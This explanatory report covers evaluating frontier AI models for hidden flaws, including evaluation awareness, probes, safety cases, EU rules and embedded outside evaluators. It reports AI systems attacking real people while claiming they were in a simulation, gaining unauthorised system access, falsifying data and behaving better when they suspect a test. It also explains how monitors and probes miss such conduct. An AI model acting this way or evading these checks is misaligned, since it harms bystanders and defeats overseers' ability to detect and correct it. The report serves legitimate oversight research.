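Järviniemi and colleagues investigated this through the model's behaviour and its chain of thought. In long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They either let the model continue in a simulated environment or asked it directly about the maintainer.

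After about four such additions, Mythos 5's outputs more often than not described an attack as harmful and out of scope. But with 16 additions, it still kept attacking in every sample. When the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all Claude models, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. A tester who only asks a model what it considers harmful can therefore get a reassuring answer even if the model will later cause that harm.

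The chain of thought wasn't much more reliable. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the attacks included any explicit reasoning about real harm. Mythos 5 also often gave bad reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. For example, it took the project's file of instructions for Claude as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers who use Claude also have such files. Järviniemi and colleagues consider this evidence of motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue. They note that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in an earlier incident, because the model's reasoning would have justified its actions.

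Activations could provide evidence of whether the model represented the maintainer as a real person while it was attacking, which AISI's method couldn't. But a deception probe might find nothing, because a model that has convinced itself of something false isn't lying. A detector of harmful intent could also fail if its developers had tested it mainly on direct questions, since Mythos 5 responded so differently to questions and to long tasks.

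### Better behaviour or better recognition?

Opus 5.5, a newer Claude model, was the only one of the seven that never attacked in these experiments. AISI's researchers think this may be partly because it more often considered, in its reasoning, that someone might be testing its alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

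Internal inspection could help settle this disagreement. Researchers could steer Opus 5.5 away from the idea of a test and rerun the same scenarios. If the attacks returned, but didn't return after equally strong steering in a random direction, the better explanation would be that the model had avoided attacking because it recognised the test. If the model still didn't attack, that would be evidence that Anthropic's training had worked, although the model might have recognised the test in a way the steering didn't affect.

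The same problem affected AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra. Before Astra's release, the institute tested it in fully simulated hacking exercises. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. OpenAI's replay of real coding tasks, by contrast, had produced fewer serious flags for Astra than for Sol. Both results could be right, because ordinary coding and hacking exercises are very different situations. But Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their experiments on the Mythos 5 incident because it recognised the simulation so often that they didn't trust the results.

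They advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. That seems right, since a model has already claimed that real people were part of a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested.

### Transcripts that nobody examined

In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6, the model whose activations Anthropic had studied closely, gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's computer system during a hacking test. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three other incidents. It found this one only in August, in a set of transcripts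 that the search had missed.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search flagged. The review found no further cases of similar or worse severity. NLAs are far too slow for a search of this size, and probes would have flagged only the problems they were trained to detect.

These incidents led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cites what the models had done in the cybersecurity tests as the reason. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had tightened internet access and set up real-time monitoring, according to its *Building a more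 secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Who checks the inspectors?

Nearly all of these findings are Anthropic's accounts of its own models. Google has described probes that screen Gemini's conversations for misuse, and OpenAI is looking into monitors based on activations. These methods monitor a model in use and don't address what it might do in situations that haven't come up yet.

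A developer chooses which internal findings to publish, and outsiders can't reproduce them without the weights. Anthropic has released its training code and NLAs for several open models, so other researchers can test the method, but they can't check what Anthropic says it found in Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. The discovery of the faulty training data is better supported than most of these findings because it doesn't rely on reading activations alone, but that data isn't public either.

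Outside reviews have also had limits. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic bypassed the institute for the first time when it released Mythos 5.1. In the institute's investigation of Mythos 5, closer cooperation gave its researchers the unredacted transcripts and the full chain of thought, and they published their own conclusions alongside Anthropic's.

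In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* of December 2026, Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is turning out to be more practical. Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems based on tools of this kind, but the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

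## What evidence a release decision could rest on

Internal checks can be useful to a developer even if they aren't reliable enough to be the main safeguard. How much they add to output tests depends on whether they catch flaws that those tests miss.

### Combining two imperfect checks

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw, and the developer has two checks, one of outputs and one of activations. Each check misses half the flawed models and passes every sound one. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are flawed. The 900 sound models pass the first check along with 50 flawed ones, so a pass lowers the chance of a flaw to 50/950, or 5.3%.

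If the two checks make their mistakes independently, the second catches 25 of the remaining 50, and a second pass lowers the chance to 25/925, or 2.7%. If both miss the same flaws, all 50 pass again and the second check adds nothing. In general, if p is the chance of a flaw beforehand and m is the share of flawed models that both checks miss, the chance after two passes is

pm/(pm + 1 − p).

| Flawed models that both checks miss | Chance of a flaw after two passes |
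|---|---|
| 50% (the same flaws) | 5.3% |
| 37.5% | 4.0% |
| 25% (independent misses) | 2.7% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| None | 0% |

In every row, each check misses half of all flaws, so testing the checks separately can't show which row applies. Researchers have to run both checks on the same models with planted flaws and count how many pass both. If 25 of 100 did, the true share could be from about 17% to 35% (at 95% confidence), which would put the remaining chance of a flaw between 1.9% and 3.7%. That estimate would apply only to flaws like the planted ones.

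Lowering the chance from 10% to below 1 in 10,000 would take eleven independent checks of this quality. If each check also wrongly flagged 5% of sound models, 43% of sound models would fail at least one.

In experiments so far, the two kinds of check have sometimes missed different things and sometimes the same things, but the results don't give a reliable figure for m. In the sandbagging game, probes gave Cedar raised scores on tests where its transcripts looked innocent. In the blackmail test, the natural language autoencoder missed suspicions that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in plain English. But in AuditBench, no tool of either kind did much better than plain chat on the hardest group of models. The two kinds of check also usually run on the same test conversations, so both can miss a trigger that never appears in them.

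Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend. Its *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if it is good at avoiding visible misbehaviour while people are watching and its reasoning is too obscure for anyone to work out how it would have acted in other situations. The same training could produce both conditions, which makes the need for both less reassuring. Evaluators can also miss a flaw that they could have detected, as the agents in AuditBench showed when they misread useful clues.

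### Which claims need internal evidence

Seth and Sankarapu of Lexsi Labs argued in May 2026 that the evidence required should depend on the claim. They consider output tests sufficient for claims about bias and robustness, and for showing that a model has a particular ability. They think a claim that a model has no hidden objective or doesn't deceive requires evidence from inside the model. They call a safety claim "fragile", though it may still be true, if no independent party can reproduce the check or if the evidence doesn't justify the claim.

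The division is sensible, but its boundaries are not entirely clear. Output tests for bias cover only the prompts and applications tested, as the hiring experiments showed. One success proves that a model has an ability, but a failure doesn't prove that it lacks one, because the model may be sandbagging. Seth and Sankarapu say that output tests are often adequate to support claims about narrow limits on a model's ability, but not the claim that its ability to cause a catastrophe is limited. They don't say exactly where the line between these claims falls.

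To assess claims that a model lacks a flaw, they rely on the argument from identical test records, which applies fully only to models that hide the flaw perfectly. In the worked example, a clean set of outputs still lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to 5.3%, because half of the flawed models would have shown the flaw in testing. Output tests can therefore provide some support for a claim that a flaw is absent, but far too little when the risk is catastrophic. Internal evidence has the same weakness, and Seth and Sankarapu agree that it can't yet provide the missing support on its own.

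They also consider the objection that statistical evidence is enough in aviation and medicine. They answer that engineers know comparatively well how an aircraft can fail, and that physics limits the conditions it will meet. Nothing similar limits what people can ask a language model to do.

A developer could present a safety case instead of claiming that a harmful property is absent. A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a developer could use evaluations to argue that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming. Another type of safety case relies on control, meaning monitoring and restrictions that limit the damage even if the model is misaligned. Seth and Sankarapu point out that this argument holds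 only while the restrictions remain effective. It therefore can't cover a model with public weights.

### A protocol with thresholds fixed in advance

For claims that need internal evidence, Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which an independent verifier tries to reproduce the developer's findings. The developer must claim that the model reliably does something in a given context, and the verifier must be able to check this on examples of its own. In their illustration, the model refuses to give detailed help with making bioweapons. Besides ordinary refusal rates, the developer submits three kinds of evidence:

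- A linear probe has to predict from the activations whether a prompt calls for the behaviour. Its AUROC must be at least 0.95 on unseen scenarios that involve concealment.
- An ablation, which switches off parts of the model, has to identify components that the refusals depend on. Switching them off must change the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training has to show that the probe's direction, or the mechanism behind the refusals, emerged during that training.

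The verifier or another independent body sets these minimums before the evaluation, and the developer can't negotiate them down. The verifier works inside a secure enclave, protected hardware that keeps the weights sealed. It has a fixed computing budget, such as one day on a single H100 chip, so it can't keep trying analyses until one gives a bad result. It publishes its report whether or not it reproduces the findings.

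The minimum AUROC of 0.95 is based on earlier deception probes, which scored 0.96 to 0.999, but similar probes did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lies. A probe that only just meets the minimum is also a weak check. At a false positive rate of 1%, it catches only half of the cases it should flag, if its scores for those cases and for the cases it shouldn't flag follow bell curves of equal width.

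A more serious problem is that a merely compliant model could pass. Suppose a model refuses to help with bioweapons only when the request looks like a test. It might still recognise dangerous requests, have learned to refuse them in safety training, and stop refusing when the verifier switches off the right components. All three findings would be correct, but the model would still help a real attacker. The claim "this model has no hidden objective" doesn't qualify for the protocol unless someone can turn it into a behaviour that the verifier can check. So the pilot, as described, can't yet test claims that something is absent from a model, which are the claims that motivated it.

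A related objection, which Seth and Sankarapu consider the strongest to their proposal, is that it may replace one fragile assurance with another that only looks more scientific. A verifier can reproduce a probe's results even if the model doesn't use what the probe detects. They reply that no single result is decisive, and that agreement among the three results is better evidence than any one of them. But the three results may share mistakes, because they all concern the same mechanism and the verifier follows the developer's published code. Seth and Sankarapu also acknowledge that a developer could train a model to have the internal patterns that the protocol rewards.

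They say they would change their minds if, for example, pilots showed that the three methods were no better than well-designed output tests at distinguishing aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones. AuditBench provides some evidence for this, since its best prompting tools beat its white-box tools, but it didn't test these three methods. If internal evidence turns out not to be reproducible, they think governments should ask developers to support narrower claims.

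The protocol also can't yet cover the largest models. According to Seth and Sankarapu, enclaves can handle probes and smaller ablations on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but full ablations on models with more than 405 billion are still only a goal.

### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act places special obligations on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) released a code of practice that describes how to meet these obligations. The code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Commission says that the code's safety chapter concerns only a small number of companies. The Commission's powers to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls apply from August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

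The code's safety chapter calls for "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations of what a model can do and tends to do. Its examples include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations and model organisms. None consists of drawing conclusions from a model's activations or weights, but these are only examples, and the state of the art can change.

The code's rules on access come closer to internal evidence. As the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises them, qualified outside evaluators must assess a model unless it is comparably safe to an earlier one or the developer can't find any evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators must have adequate access, such as access to activations and gradients. After release, independent evaluators must have access to the model's most capable version, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, but the code doesn't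 mention activations at this stage. So the code makes internal inspection possible before release but doesn't require anyone to base a conclusion on it.

One provision could eventually require more than output tests. Another summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025) explains that developers must use methods that minimise deception by the model during evaluations. It is hard to see how a developer could show from outputs alone whether a model is behaving well because it recognises a test. Apollo Research (2026) argues that such evaluation awareness is a reason to give outside evaluators white-box access.

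Before putting a model on the market, a developer that follows the code must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The developer must allow a safety margin that accounts for weaknesses in its assessments and the past accuracy of similar ones, but nobody has a record of that accuracy for assessments of hidden objectives. The report must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples help readers understand a test but reveal little about rare failures. If 1% of the transcripts contain a failure, five random transcripts will include one only about 5% of the time.

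According to Seth and Sankarapu, California's SB 53, from September 2025, relies on disclosure and prompt incident reporting. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required third parties to make safety determinations, but the governor vetoed it. Seth and Sankarapu classify the evidence accepted under SB 53 as output tests and documents, so the law doesn't call for evidence from inside the model. They argue that outsiders would still need access to a model's internals to check some of the claims about catastrophic risk that developers make under the law.

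### Access before the model is finished

Evaluators with good access to a finished model may still not reach a conclusion about it. *A Science of Scheming* lists Apollo Research's pre-release assessments, including three days of testing a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also said it might be in an evaluation in 41–51% of samples, and Apollo concluded that the low rates weren't substantial evidence about its alignment either way. Gemini 4 Argon also misbehaved less than its predecessors, but it once addressed its evaluators directly, writing "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

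Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo argues that tests of the final version couldn't have caught the behaviour behind the break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. Besides evaluation awareness, Apollo gives two other reasons: a model can do serious damage while only its developer is using it, and the risk depends partly on the developer's own monitoring and procedures. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told Axios that external deployment was "no longer the important barrier for harm" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

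Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published in October, lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment and control:

1. Training didn't reward subversion.
2. Strong evaluations suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it while the developer was using it internally.
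4. Reasoning about it would be detected.

Conventional release tests address only the second claim. Checking the first requires training data and records, and checking the third requires logs. Internal inspection could help most with the fourth, especially as models write out less of their reasoning.

Training records can also change what a clean result means. Suppose the developer in the earlier example retrains the 50 flawed models that fail the first check until they pass. If retraining repairs half of them and only hides the flaw in the others, all 1,000 models pass but 75 are still flawed. The chance of a flaw is 5.3% for a model that passed the first time and 50% for one that passed only after retraining. An evaluator who sees only the final model can't tell which group it belongs to.

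Apollo Research proposes three ways to obtain evidence from a model's training. Evaluators could test intermediate versions of the model, which might show a tendency that later training hides. They could inspect the training data and rewards, perhaps starting with what the model learned between two versions that behave differently. They could also review the developer's record of problems it noticed during training and how it responded. This evidence is less likely to miss the flaws that tests of the finished model miss. For example, training data confirmed why Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in the wrong language.

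Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to detect during training, and these methods have not been tested on a coherent schemer that emerged from ordinary training, because nobody has yet seen one. Apollo also plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in developers adopting them. But others support the idea. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

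According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leading AI companies committed in September to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI announced its first four assessors in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months to examine the four claims. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and Goodfire will analyse model internals.

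This is much more access than a few days with a finished model, but it appears much more restricted than OpenAI's chief executive had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes the same criticism and quotes some of the terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

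Goodfire, which inspects models internally, will publish some of what it learns, but Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that Goodfire's assessments are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers. The work may well help OpenAI fix problems during training, but it isn't set up to give outsiders an independent verdict on whether a model is safe to release.
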